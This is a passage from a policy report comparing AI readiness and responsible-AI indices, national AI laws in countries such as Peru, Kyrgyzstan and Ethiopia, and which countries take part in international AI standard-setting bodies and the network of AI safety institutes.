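High-income countries hold nineteen of the top twenty places in both the Oxford index and the responsible AI index. The exceptions are China in the Oxford index and Brazil in the responsible AI index. Rwanda is the highest-ranked low-income country in both, at 74th and 66th respectively. South Sudan comes second to last in one and last in the other. The two teams used different questions, weights and researchers, so this pattern is unlikely to result from their methods, although both teams find less evidence where governments publish little.

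The order among the leaders is much less certain, and so is a country's movement from one edition to the next. The United States ranked fifth in the first edition of the Responsible AI index, according to Levy Yeyati's appendix, and ranks 27th in the second. American policy changed between the two editions, but so did the index. For instance, the first edition counted work by universities and companies, while the second counts only civil society groups. The fall in rank is therefore poor evidence that Americans lost protection.

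A country's rank can change within a single edition. Cruz reported Taiwan at 26th and Indonesia at 42nd in the Oxford table of December 2025, but the corrected table a month later had them at 31st and 46th. Press reports also disagree about where Kazakhstan started and finished. The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia's Leader in AI Readiness* describes a rise from 76th to 60th, while The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness* describes a rise from 72nd, two editions earlier, to 58th.

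### How governments use the rankings

Governments publicise the most flattering parts of good results. Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* highlights Egypt's perfect score for policy capacity and its rise of 14 places. The rise came from a gain of 1.9 points between two editions that used different methods. Cambodia's telecommunications ministry issued a press release about the country's move from 145th to 118th, which AKP's *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (2026) reported as "remarkable progress". The Saudi state news agency announced that the country had come first in its region, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025).

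Some governments aim for a particular rank. Levy Yeyati notes that Saudi Arabia's data and AI strategy aims for a place among the top 15 countries in AI. The Oxford index now ranks the country 15th. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation says in *+14 spots in a year* that the country aims to be in the world's top three for AI adoption in the public sector. Ukraine is 27th on that pillar of the Oxford index.

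The quickest way to climb the rankings is usually to publish a document. Jamaica rose from 122nd to 99th in the Oxford index after it published an AI strategy, which Iida and colleagues credit with strengthening its readiness. Jamaica scores 50 for policy capacity. If it scored 23, as Trinidad and Tobago does, its total would be 2.7 points lower and it would rank about 107th. To gain the same 2.7 points from infrastructure, it would have to raise that score by almost 11 points, which means paying for networks, data and computing power. The strategy explains perhaps eight of the 23 places Jamaica gained, and the index's new method may explain many of the others.

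The Tashkent Times reports that Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Uzbekistan and Zambia formalised their plans for AI in 2024. In the 2025 edition, all five score higher for policy capacity than for infrastructure, and Nigeria's policy capacity score is twice its infrastructure score.

The Responsible AI index rewards documents too. A guideline can earn nine of the 22 points on a topic. In theory, one very broad guideline that covered all 17 topics well would add

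0.6 × (9/22) × 100 = 24.5 points

to a country's total, nearly as much as the average country in the Global South scores altogether. No company or ministry would have to obey it. The IMF index is harder to influence in this way, because it has no entry for AI strategies.

Levy Yeyati warns of "investing for the index", where governments spend on strategies, patents and showcase institutions to raise their scores, and neglect the uses of AI that would help people most. His evidence is suggestive at best. He cites the high-profile AI ministries of the United Arab Emirates, and Latin American governments that published strategies in English with almost no budget, which he describes as anecdotal. The study does not compare what governments did with what they would have done without the rankings. Iida and colleagues find that many countries with strategies lack dedicated funding, but this could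 be because governments wrote the strategies for show or because they lacked money.

Pressure from a ranking can also do some good. A strategy that a ministry wrote to gain points may still name a responsible official and give campaigners something to quote. Of the 135 governments, 126 now show a commitment to responsible AI, but the average score is only 35. In the foreword to the report by Adams and colleagues, Vilas Dhar warns that once nearly every government can point to a commitment, the pressure to turn it into protection may fade.

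Levy Yeyati proposes that each country instead choose its own priorities from a menu and measure its progress towards them, with no overall ranking. Countries would no longer compete for places, but a government could choose goals it had nearly reached, and outsiders would find it harder to see who was falling behind. He would therefore keep a conventional composite index as well. He proposes a 12-month trial in Latin America, which the Inter-American Development Bank, with which he is affiliated, would help to run.

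## How far national income explains the gap

Rich countries score highest on most measures of AI policy, but that pattern does not explain why poorer countries score lower. Their governments may lack the means to regulate AI, have other priorities, or be unable to impose terms on the foreign companies that supply it. These explanations differ on which countries are likely to have strong rules and what would lead the others to adopt them.

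### Capacity, choice and bargaining power

According to the capacity explanation, the gap exists because poorer governments lack money, trained staff and infrastructure. If so, protection should rise steadily with income, cheap measures should spread before expensive ones, and outside funding should make a visible difference. Robert Opp leans towards this view in his foreword to the Responsible AI index, describing many implementation gaps as "development gaps".

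If policy choice explains more of the gap than national income does, countries with similar incomes should differ widely in their AI safety rules, and some rich countries should have weak ones. A change of government could then affect a country's rules more than a grant would.

Vilas Dhar, in the other foreword, prefers an explanation based on bargaining power. He argues that governments in the Global South are held back by having to regulate technologies they depend on and cannot yet replace, not by a lack of imagination or legal skill. Adams and colleagues add that many governments want to attract investment and secure access to infrastructure dominated by technology companies. If this explanation is right, governments should regulate their own ministries more boldly than foreign suppliers, and large markets or blocs should get further than small countries acting alone.

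### Which countries beat the prediction

The main statistical evidence for policy choice comes from a World Bank economist. Mandon (2025), in *Beyond the AI Divide*, compared the IMF's preparedness scores with what each country's economic complexity would predict. Complexity here means how varied and sophisticated a country's exports and research are. Mandon combined two published indices into a scale from 0 (Mali) to 1 (the United States) and fitted a straight line, giving populous countries more weight:

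predicted IMF score = α + β × complexity

Rwanda has a complexity of 0.246 and a predicted score of 0.388. Its actual score is 0.437, so it beats the prediction by 0.049.

Across 125 countries, complexity accounts for 79% of the variation in scores, or 70% when countries are weighted by population. Among the 69 middle-income countries, it accounts for only 45%. Mandon infers that policy matters more in these countries, partly because many of their governments can afford ambitious programmes. However, the unexplained variation also includes the effects of other factors, such as oil income and political crises, as well as errors in the data.

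Kazakhstan, for example, exceeds its predicted score by 0.16, more than any other country in the sample. Mandon notes that its economic complexity is low because it exports mainly oil, gas and minerals, but those exports also earn money that can pay for networks and schools. Azerbaijan, Mongolia and the United Arab Emirates, which also rely on fuels or minerals, exceed their predicted scores by at least 0.12. However, the oil exporters Iraq, Libya and Venezuela fall well below theirs.

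About half of the 125 countries score higher than predicted, as expected with a fitted line. Mandon counts a country as an "overperformer" only if it also exceeds a minimum score for its income group, which leaves 24.

| Income group | Minimum score | Overperformers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.7 | Australia, Denmark, Finland, Hong Kong, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Korea |
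| Upper-middle | 0.5 | Albania, China, Costa Rica, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Ukraine |
| Lower-middle and low | 0.4 | Ghana, India, Morocco, Rwanda, Sri Lanka, Tunisia, Viet Nam |

An appendix table labels Brazil an overperformer and China and India not, but the scores beside those labels support the list above.

Rwanda is the only low-income country on the list because the minimum score excludes the others. Burkina Faso, Mali and Togo exceeded their predicted scores by more than Rwanda did, but they scored only about 0.3. Yemen also scored higher than predicted during a civil war, a result that is hard to attribute to good AI policy.

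Rwanda's margin also depends on which countries it is compared with. Mandon fitted separate lines for different income groups, so Rwanda's prediction is based on how other low- and lower-middle-income countries perform. The line for all 125 countries would predict about 0.42 for Rwanda, which would cut its margin to less than 0.02. Ghana would be almost exactly on that line.

Mandon's account of Rwanda's success also supports the capacity explanation. He credits the country's centralised decision-making, but also its good tax collection, its work with donors and its large allocation of World Bank development funds. Rwanda chose to spend on digital policy, but it also had more to spend than many countries at its income level.

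A country's history also helps predict its IMF score, including conditions that existed long before governments made choices about AI. Mandon tested 67 historical, political and economic variables. The strongest predictor was life expectancy in 1960, with a 99.8% probability of belonging in the model, followed by the number of years the economy had been open to trade. Frequent coups and revolutions predicted lower scores. Income per person in 1960 had a probability of only 0.5%, but income may still matter, because people in richer countries generally lived longer and life expectancy may be a proxy for wealth.

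### Is regulation the main driver?

The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, Mandon's summary of the study, names regulation and ethics as the top driver of overperformance in every income group. It therefore advises governments to start with governance and not infrastructure. The evidence is how much each pillar contributes to the overperformers' total scores:

| Pillar | Low and lower-middle income | Upper-middle income | High income |
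|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 22.0% | 28.8% | 24.7% |
| Human capital and labour market | 25.3% | 24.0% | 23.1% |
| Innovation and integration | 22.6% | 22.7% | 24.3% |
| Regulation and ethics | 30.1% | 24.5% | 27.9% |

In the upper-middle-income group, infrastructure contributes most, and regulation contributes slightly less than the 25% that would be an equal share. The averages give more weight to populous countries, so the figures for the two poorer groups mostly reflect India and China.

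Regulation's 30% share of the overperformers' total scores does not explain why they scored higher than predicted, because regulation may make up the same share in poor countries that fell short. Mandon shows that some overperformers, such as Malaysia, score better on regulation than the average for other countries at their income level. But his regressions use only total scores, so they do not isolate the effect of regulation.

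The pillar measures the general quality of government and law, so it also does not count the responsible AI offices of Ghana and Rwanda, which Mandon and the World Bank cite. Other examples, such as the AI guidelines Malaysia published in September 2024 and the national AI office it opened that December, came too late to affect scores for 2023.

The data do support the more modest claim that countries with effective governments and adaptable laws tend to be better prepared to adopt AI. This finding is at least as much about what governments can do as what they choose to do, since a competent civil service takes decades to build. Mandon himself warns that other countries cannot simply copy Singapore, whose approach relies on decades of trust between government and industry.

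### Four exceptions and their laws

Peru, Kyrgyzstan, Brazil and Ethiopia stand out for their rules or for acting on them. Only Peru scores higher than Mandon predicts, and its score is just below his minimum.

| Country | IMF score | Predicted score | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 0.49 | 0.46 | Broad binding decree on AI |
| Kyrgyzstan | 0.43 | 0.50 | Right to challenge automated decisions |
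| Brazil | 0.50 | 0.63 | Many government programmes |
| Ethiopia | 0.25 | 0.42 | Binding data protection law |

A study of which countries are unusually ready to adopt AI would therefore miss some of those that have done most to regulate it.

Peru's Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM covers 13 of the Responsible AI index's 17 policy topics, more than any other binding AI rules in the Global South. Peru was the first Latin American country with a legal framework specifically for AI, according to CELE, an Argentine research centre on free expression. The decree, *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025) from the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros (the prime minister's office), bans mass surveillance without a legal basis and the use of personality profiles to predict crimes. It classes as high-risk any AI that helps decide, for example, who gets a job, a loan or social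 benefits.

The decree is stricter with public bodies than with companies. A ministry must assess the impact of a high-risk system before using it, but for a company the assessment is voluntary. Companies must still explain high-risk systems to users, keep records of how they work and have people oversee important decisions. The lighter rules for companies fit the bargaining-power explanation, although a government that simply wanted to help business might write the same rules.

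Enforcement has barely begun. The decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the law firm Osterling's notice *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). Peru's score in the Responsible AI index, whose evidence ends in September 2025, therefore included credit for rules that did not yet apply. The first deadlines, for central government and for larger companies that use AI in fields such as health, education and finance, passed only in September 2026. Other deadlines run until 2029, and the smallest municipalities may choose whether to comply.

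The decree provides no extra money. The government's digital secretariat supervises compliance but has to refer breaches to other authorities for punishment. In February 2026, congress member Jiménez Heredia proposed a bill, *Proyecto de Ley que complementa y fortalece el marco de gobernanza*, that would add audits, a public register of high-risk systems and compulsory impact assessments for companies. The bill includes no new money either.

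Kyrgyzstan's Digital Code of July 2025 lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court. It also requires risk assessments for AI systems and public test results for the more dangerous ones, according to ICNL's presentation *Цифровой кодекс*. The Jogorku Kenesh, the country's parliament, hoped the Code would attract investors as well as protect rights, according to its *Справка-обоснование к проекту Цифрового кодекса Кыргызской Республики*. Fear of losing investment therefore does not always stop a small country from passing binding rules.

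Kyrgyzstan's penalties are small. The maximum fine for a company that uses AI maliciously is 65,000 soms, or about $740, according to 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan introduces fines for digital violations*. None of the main fines the article lists is for skipping a risk assessment. The Digital Code leaves the choice of regulator to the cabinet. The Code was due to take effect in 2026, according to Kabar's *Digital Code of Kyrgyzstan comes into force in 2026*. 24.kg describes the separate law on fines both as in force and as starting in six months, and enforcement remains unproven.

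Brazil has relied more on government action than on binding law. It is one of 15 countries with both a policy and a government programme on buying AI, and five agencies built an online platform to help public bodies buy it. It is also one of seven countries in the Global South that have acted on a framework for AI's environmental impact. Some of the evidence is thin, however. On workers' rights, it consists of a ministry working group and a public hearing, which may lead to protection but do not provide any. Brazil had not passed its general AI bill by the end of July 2026.

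Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law requires employers to tell staff about automated decisions. It also lets people contest a decision made by a computer alone and ask for a human to intervene. Ethiopia is one of the poorer countries in Mandon's sample, yet these rights are enforceable. However, they concern personal data and would not help the government detect a dangerous model. Adams and colleagues' account of the law's provisions is not evidence that anyone has used them successfully.

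Kazakhstan has since adopted binding rules in its law *On Artificial Intelligence* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2025), which was due to take effect in January 2026. Under the law, however, owners classify the risk of their own systems (EY, 2025). Low or middle income does not prevent a government from writing binding rules. Income may matter more for enforcement, which needs inspectors and funding every year.

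### Rich countries with weak protection

High income does not guarantee protection either. Kuwait, Barbados, and Antigua and Barbuda are wealthy but have low Responsible AI scores. The two Caribbean countries have very small populations, so their governments may be short of specialists, a capacity problem that income per person does not measure.

Saudi Arabia relies heavily on soft law, and lack of money is a less plausible explanation there than in poorer countries. Rich governments can also afford harmful systems. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are among the 35 countries with documented cases of government misuse of AI.

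The United States is the hardest case for the bargaining-power explanation. Its federal government has more leverage over leading AI companies than any other government, yet it relies on a voluntary code for frontier safety. The EU fits the explanation better, because Croatia or Latvia alone could hardly have imposed the AI Act on American companies, but the EU could do so for all its members.

### Attention to safety in African AI policy

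*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) studies governments' priorities through their own documents. It covers 35 speeches, press releases and public statements made by ten African governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, as well as AI strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the African Union.

The researchers coded the strategies for tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and depth, meaning how specific the plans are about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. They sorted the speeches and statements by whether a government mainly promotes development, mainly stresses governance or combines the two. They read each document in full because they judged the collection too small and varied for automated text analysis.

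All 14 strategies put a high emphasis on development. Attention to safety varies much more:

| Attention to safety | National strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

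Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments give comparatively little attention to safety. Their table only partly supports this, because seven of the 13 national strategies rate medium or higher. Their stronger finding is that the governments focus on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs, and say little about the concentration of power, technological dependence or the dangers of increasingly capable models.

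The study also does not report whether two people coded the documents independently and agreed. It rates 13 of the 14 strategies "substantive" in depth, so that measure barely distinguishes between them. It includes no strategies from rich countries, though those may also put development first. Iluobe and Selvan accept that Africa is not unique in doing so.

Public statements also do not reliably predict policy. Ethiopia's statements rate low on safety, and its prime minister has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". Yet Ethiopia has a binding law on automated decisions, and its AI strategy rates medium-high on safety, while the strategy of Egypt, a richer country, rates low.

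The findings could mean that governments are neglecting safety. Iluobe and Selvan argue that safety should not be put off as a luxury, because some harms have already occurred. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for instance, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. They also argue that large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent, and that early decisions about infrastructure and rules will be hard to reverse.

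Governments may instead be setting reasonable priorities with scarce resources. A ministry with a handful of specialists can act against election fakes but has little influence over how an American or Chinese company trains its next model. Where many citizens lack electricity or a clinic, a laboratory for testing frontier models may be a poor use of public money. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this argument, since they agree that no country can manage the largest risks alone.

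A shortage of money and specialists can justify not building a testing laboratory, but it is a weak reason to omit cheap protections. For example, a government can publish a list of the algorithms it uses without a laboratory or many specialists. Colombia's rules of September 2025 require public bodies to disclose what each system is for, what data it uses and who developed it. Yet Adams and colleagues found a framework or programme on such disclosure in only 13 of the 98 countries they studied in the Global South. The Gambia, one of the world's poorest countries, has a policy that gives internet and mobile companies duties to protect children from online harms, including those that involve AI. These examples suggest that adopting inexpensive measures is partly a matter of choice, even in countries that lack the capacity for expensive ones.

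### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Current scores are not enough to settle the question, because poor countries tend to have small budgets, urgent competing needs and little influence over suppliers at the same time. Observing what happens after only one of these has changed would be more informative.

| Change | If capacity is the obstacle | If choice is the obstacle | If bargaining power is the obstacle |
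|---|---|---|---|
| Donors fund inspectors and testers | Enforcement rises broadly | Little changes, or the staff promote AI instead | Enforcement rises against ministries and local firms, but not foreign suppliers |
| A new law adds penalties but no money | Few cases follow | Cases follow if the government now wants them | Cases follow mainly against ministries and local firms |
| Several countries buy AI jointly | Shared expertise helps somewhat | Contracts change only if governments ask for safeguards | Suppliers accept terms they refused to each country alone |

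Comparing countries before and after funding could mislead, because donors tend to choose governments that already want to act. A better approach would be to fund similar countries at different times, in random order if possible, and compare those that have received money with those still waiting. Researchers should count inspections, rejected systems and successful complaints rather than published strategies, which may not protect anyone.

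Countries that procure jointly may get better terms because of their combined buying power or because the group can afford expert lawyers. If a country hired equally good lawyers on its own and still got worse terms, that would suggest that buying power made the difference.

Peru's decree makes it possible to study the effect of a legal duty within one country. The larger types of municipality must comply by September 2028, compliance is optional for the smaller ones, and none gets extra money. If municipalities just above the dividing line do much more than similar ones just below it, the legal duty matters even without funding. If both groups do almost nothing, lack of capacity becomes the more likely explanation.

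## Who writes the standards, and who takes part

Countries such as Peru and Ethiopia have written their own AI rules but had little part in writing most international texts on AI. Standard-setting for AI consists of writing technical standards, developing methods for testing models, and negotiating political commitments between governments. Different bodies carry out each activity, and rich countries dominate some activities more than others.

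Counts of member countries, the usual evidence of who takes part in writing standards, show only which countries have the right to attend and, in some bodies, to vote. A country has a voice if its representatives attend, draft text and comment on other people's drafts. It has influence if the final text differs from what it would have been without them. Influence is hard to prove because few standards bodies let outsiders see their drafts.

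### How an international AI standard is made

The main technical committee is JTC 1/SC 42, a joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the voluntary standard on managing AI systems. ISO and IEC are both federations of national standards bodies, with one member per country. According to ISO, the committee was created in 2017 and its secretariat is the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit. The chair, Wael Diab, is also from the United States and serves until the end of 2027.

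Countries can join as participating members, which vote on the committee's decisions and are expected to do so regularly, or as observers, which receive documents and may comment. A standard goes through these steps:

1. A member or working group proposes a project, with an outline and a nominated editor.
2. Participating members vote on the proposal for twelve weeks. The project starts if enough of them approve and at least five promise to supply experts.
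3. Experts in a working group write the text by consensus, which means that nobody keeps up a serious objection.
4. Committee members comment on the draft, and the experts revise it.
5. All national members of ISO and IEC, including observers, may vote on the near-final text. It passes if at least two thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count.
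6. ISO and IEC publish the standard.

Technical specifications and technical reports, which carry less weight, need only the committee's approval. A simple majority of the participating members who vote is enough for routine decisions, according to Metanorma's copy of the ISO/IEC procedures.

These rules give poorer countries more formal power than their numbers suggest. Suppose 28 of the 41 participating members voting on a near-final text are high-income countries, roughly the committee's make-up in recent years. If all 28 vote in favour and the other 13 vote against, the text gets 68% of the votes, just over two thirds. But 32% of the votes are against it, so it fails the second test. The 13 could therefore block a standard if they acted together and gave technical reasons.

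In practice, members do not vote by income group. They vote after experts in a working group have settled most of the wording, and a country without an expert in the group has no say there. The procedures count travel and experts' time as part of the cost of making a standard and encourage remote participation, but they include no funding for anyone to take part.

### Members, officers and editors

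ISO counted 31 participating members and 16 observers on the committee in December 2020. The committee has since grown to about 40 participating members and 25 observers. The table sorts the participating members by World Bank income group and compares them with the people who run the committee and edit its texts. The last row covers the parent committee, JTC 1, which oversees information technology standards in general.

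| Group | Total | High | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members of SC 42 (approximate) | 41 | 28 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Editor posts reappointed, October 2024 | 27 | 23 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Officer posts, November 2024 | 17 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Countries at the JTC 1 meeting, May 2026 | 25 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

High-income countries make up about 68% of the members but hold 85% of the editor posts and 88% of the officer posts. The three low-income members, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwanda and Uganda, hold neither kind of post, although their experts may still comment on drafts.

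Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom each held four editor posts, and China and India each held two, according to *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). Two of the officers listed by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) came from outside the high-income group, one from China and one from South Africa. The South African represented a partner committee on language and terminology, not SC 42 itself.

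Attendance by poorer countries also varies from one meeting to the next. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) lists 27 participating members for the parent committee's meeting in Chengdu, China, in November 2025. Ten were middle-income countries, including Ecuador, Lebanon and Zimbabwe. For the São Paulo meeting six months later, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists only five middle-income countries: Brazil, China, India, Nigeria and South Africa. No low-income country appears on either list. Two meetings are too few to show a trend, but a country that attends only occasionally will find it hard to follow a standard that takes three years to write.

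Outside organisations can also contribute to SC 42 but cannot vote. ISO lists 29 of them, including UNESCO and the World Trade Organization. Ten are European bodies, such as the European Commission, the European Parliament and the European Trade Union Confederation. No regional organisation from Africa, Asia or Latin America is on the list.

### Companies and the Chinese contribution

National committees choose the experts, many of whom work for companies. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the committee that prepares American positions for SC 42. The committee's participants include IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as American arms of Nokia and Mitsubishi Electric. A multinational with offices in several countries can take part in several national committees, so an expert's nationality does not always show whose interests they represent. Countries without large technology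 firms have fewer people whose employers will pay for this work.

China's role has grown quickly. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) counts more than 100 Chinese experts registered with SC 42. They have led six published international documents and are leading five more. One published document covers the controllability of automated AI systems, which bears directly on safety, and one in development gives guidance on the risks of generative AI. SESEC also reports that Chinese experts lead two of the committee's five working groups, those on data and computational approaches. An American led the data group in November 2024.

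This effort is government policy. China's industry ministry set a target of taking part in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026. Companies do much of the work. Alibaba Cloud staff, for example, contribute to the international guidance on generative AI while drafting a Chinese standard on the same subject. Rich regions can also afford to follow standards work abroad, as Europeans do in China through an office called SESEC.

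Western countries are therefore not the only ones with influence in the technical committee. But China's rise is weak evidence that other developing countries can gain influence too, because they do not have its companies, research institutes or budget.

### Six proposals, and what became of them

The resolutions from SC 42's October 2024 meeting in Versailles show some of what members do beyond joining. The committee agreed to put six proposed projects to a vote, with editors nominated from four Asian countries, and recorded which members objected.

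| Proposed project | Editor's country | Objections | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for describing machine learning models | China | United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| Removing identities from machine learning data | India | United States | 1 |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | 3 |
| Template for documenting ethical implications | South Korea | Germany, United Kingdom | 2 |
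| Framework for human-machine teaming | Japan | None | 1 |
| Quality of generative AI output data | India | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom, United States | 4 |

India, a lower-middle-income country, is the best test of whether a poorer country can do more than attend meetings. Its experts were due to edit three of the new projects, half the total. The United States, which provides the committee's chair and secretariat, objected to all three but could not stop any of them from going to a vote. India clearly had a voice in the committee and influence over its agenda.

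It is less clear that India changed the content of a standard. The resolutions that started the votes do not give the results. An editor has to record what the experts agree on and cannot simply add national preferences. Gautam Banerjee, an Indian editor, had earlier worked on ISO/IEC 24668, a standard on managing big data analytics published in 2022. His work shows that an Indian expert can guide a text, but not that any clause reflects Indian priorities. To prove that, researchers would need to compare successive drafts and the comments on them, but the committee keeps its working documents behind a login.

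By December 2025 the Chinese project had advanced to an approved work item, ISO/IEC 25623, despite initial British and American objections.

The United States objected to the four projects with Chinese or Indian editors and to neither of the other two, but this is weak evidence of hostility towards poorer countries because there were only six projects. The resolutions record no reasons, and members can object because a proposal is vague or overlaps with existing work. The United Kingdom also objected to four of the six, and at the same meeting it opposed routine changes to the schedules of other projects.

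Brazil took part in the meeting but abstained on all six decisions, so it would be hard to argue that it influenced them. Brazil and India would look the same in membership figures.

### The European committee and the ITU

JTC 21 writes the standards for the European Union's AI Act. It is a committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and its members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. Most of these countries are high-income, and none is lower-middle-income or low-income. Governments in Africa and Latin America cannot vote on the standards, even if their companies will have to meet them to sell in Europe. An American or Chinese company can take part through a European subsidiary, if a national committee admits it.

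Europe also has a lot of influence in the global committee. About 20 of SC 42's 41 participating members belong to CEN and CENELEC, while the United States and China have one vote each. If the Europeans voted together, they could block any standard, but they often disagree. In Versailles, Germany and the United Kingdom objected to projects that most other European members accepted. An agreement also lets ISO and CEN develop texts jointly, and in 2022 SC 42 set up a group to look for European projects suited to this.

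The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, is formally the most open of the three bodies. It has 194 member states, including almost every low-income country, and companies can join its technical work for a fee. It writes AI standards mainly for networks, video and other uses of communications technology.

Open membership does not produce equal participation at the ITU either. A summit on AI standards that the ITU, ISO and IEC held in Seoul in December 2025 drew about 270 participants from 49 countries, a quarter of the ITU's members (ITU, 2026). At a January 2026 meeting of the group that advises on the ITU's standards work, Bhutan and Botswana had one delegate each, and Botswana's took part remotely, according to the ITU's participant list. Australia also sent only one person, so a small delegation does not always reflect poverty. But Australia has experts in both SC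 42 and the network of safety institutes, while Bhutan belongs to neither.

According to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*, speakers from the UN and standards bodies agreed that developing countries need to be included in standards-setting and helped to build expertise. About 700 AI standards and technical reports already exist, and even reading the relevant ones would be a burden for a small ministry.

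### Testing methods and the network of safety institutes

Methods for testing advanced models come from a much smaller group. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Kenya News Agency reported that the United States was the first chair. The members chose to work on managing the risks of synthetic content, testing foundation models (large models that many products are built on) and assessing risk. They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many kinds of participants, repeated over time and reproducible, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

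The network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The United Kingdom coordinates it. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflects the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network still examines safeguards and dangerous capabilities, but its stated purpose is now to improve the science of measurement.

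The network still had the same ten members in July 2026, according to the British AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Kenya was the only African member and the only one that was not high-income. The network had no members from Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia. China and India were not members, although both have bodies that work on AI safety. Rich countries therefore made up nine tenths of the network, compared with about two thirds of SC 42's voting members.

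The main reason is probably that the network consists of governments that can help test advanced models. Few countries have the specialists and computers for that, and a small group can agree on methods faster than a large one. These are reasonable grounds for starting small, but they do not explain why the group has stayed the same size, or why China, which has both the specialists and the computers, is outside it. Geopolitics more likely explains China's absence.

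The members have run joint tests to see whether different institutes get the same results from the same model. A pilot in late 2024 showed how much small differences in method could change a score. A second exercise, in 2025, tested models in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu, and a third tested AI agents.

In February 2026, the network published eight points of agreement in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most concern scientific practice, such as setting clear objectives and reporting uncertainty. The last is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently depending on where people use a system.

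This point reflects a concern of many poorer countries, and Kenya's membership may have helped to get Swahili into the tests. But Singapore, a rich country with four official languages, led much of the multilingual work and would have had its own reasons to press for it. The point is not evidence of Kenyan influence without a record of who proposed it.

The network's first full guidance on best practice followed in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. It covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. AISI says it builds on guidance from NIST, the American standards agency. The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each wrote a companion paper. The French paper, on testing with limited resources, may be the most useful to a poor country. It recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform,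 and running light tests before expensive ones. Kenya is not named as the author of any of these documents, though it may have commented on them.

### Political agreements outside the United Nations

The best-known figures on exclusion concern political agreements. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General appointed an advisory body of 39 experts on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined which of the UN's 193 member states were party to seven international initiatives:

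- the AI principles of the OECD (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)

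Seven countries were party to all of them, 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, were party to none, and the other 68 were party to some.

Seven countries were party to all seven texts in the sample. This was the maximum possible, because one text is a statement by the G7, whose only member countries are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The count would still have been seven if every other country had signed the other six texts, so it is a limited measure of participation.

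The figure of 118 is better evidence, because a country had to join only one of the seven to avoid being counted. But it still depends on the sample. The advisory body left out regional agreements and UN texts, such as the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, which almost every country has adopted. If it had included either, it would have counted far fewer countries as having no part in AI governance.

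Regional texts can also raise issues that global ones neglect. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024, which dozens of African experts helped to prepare. The strategy has separate categories for environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres' water use, and for risks to African values, including the loss of local knowledge. These categories differ from those of the EU's AI Act. However, the strategy is non-binding, and Okolo and Raji argue that frameworks from the Global North are gaining influence without the participation of most of the "Global Majority" (their term for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania).

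Iluobe and Selvan found that African governments mostly overlook long-term risks such as the concentration of power. Addressing these risks requires agreement with the countries where the leading developers are based, so regional and national strategies are less able to substitute for taking part in global negotiations.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly established two bodies in which all UN members have a role, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The advisory body had recommended both in some form.

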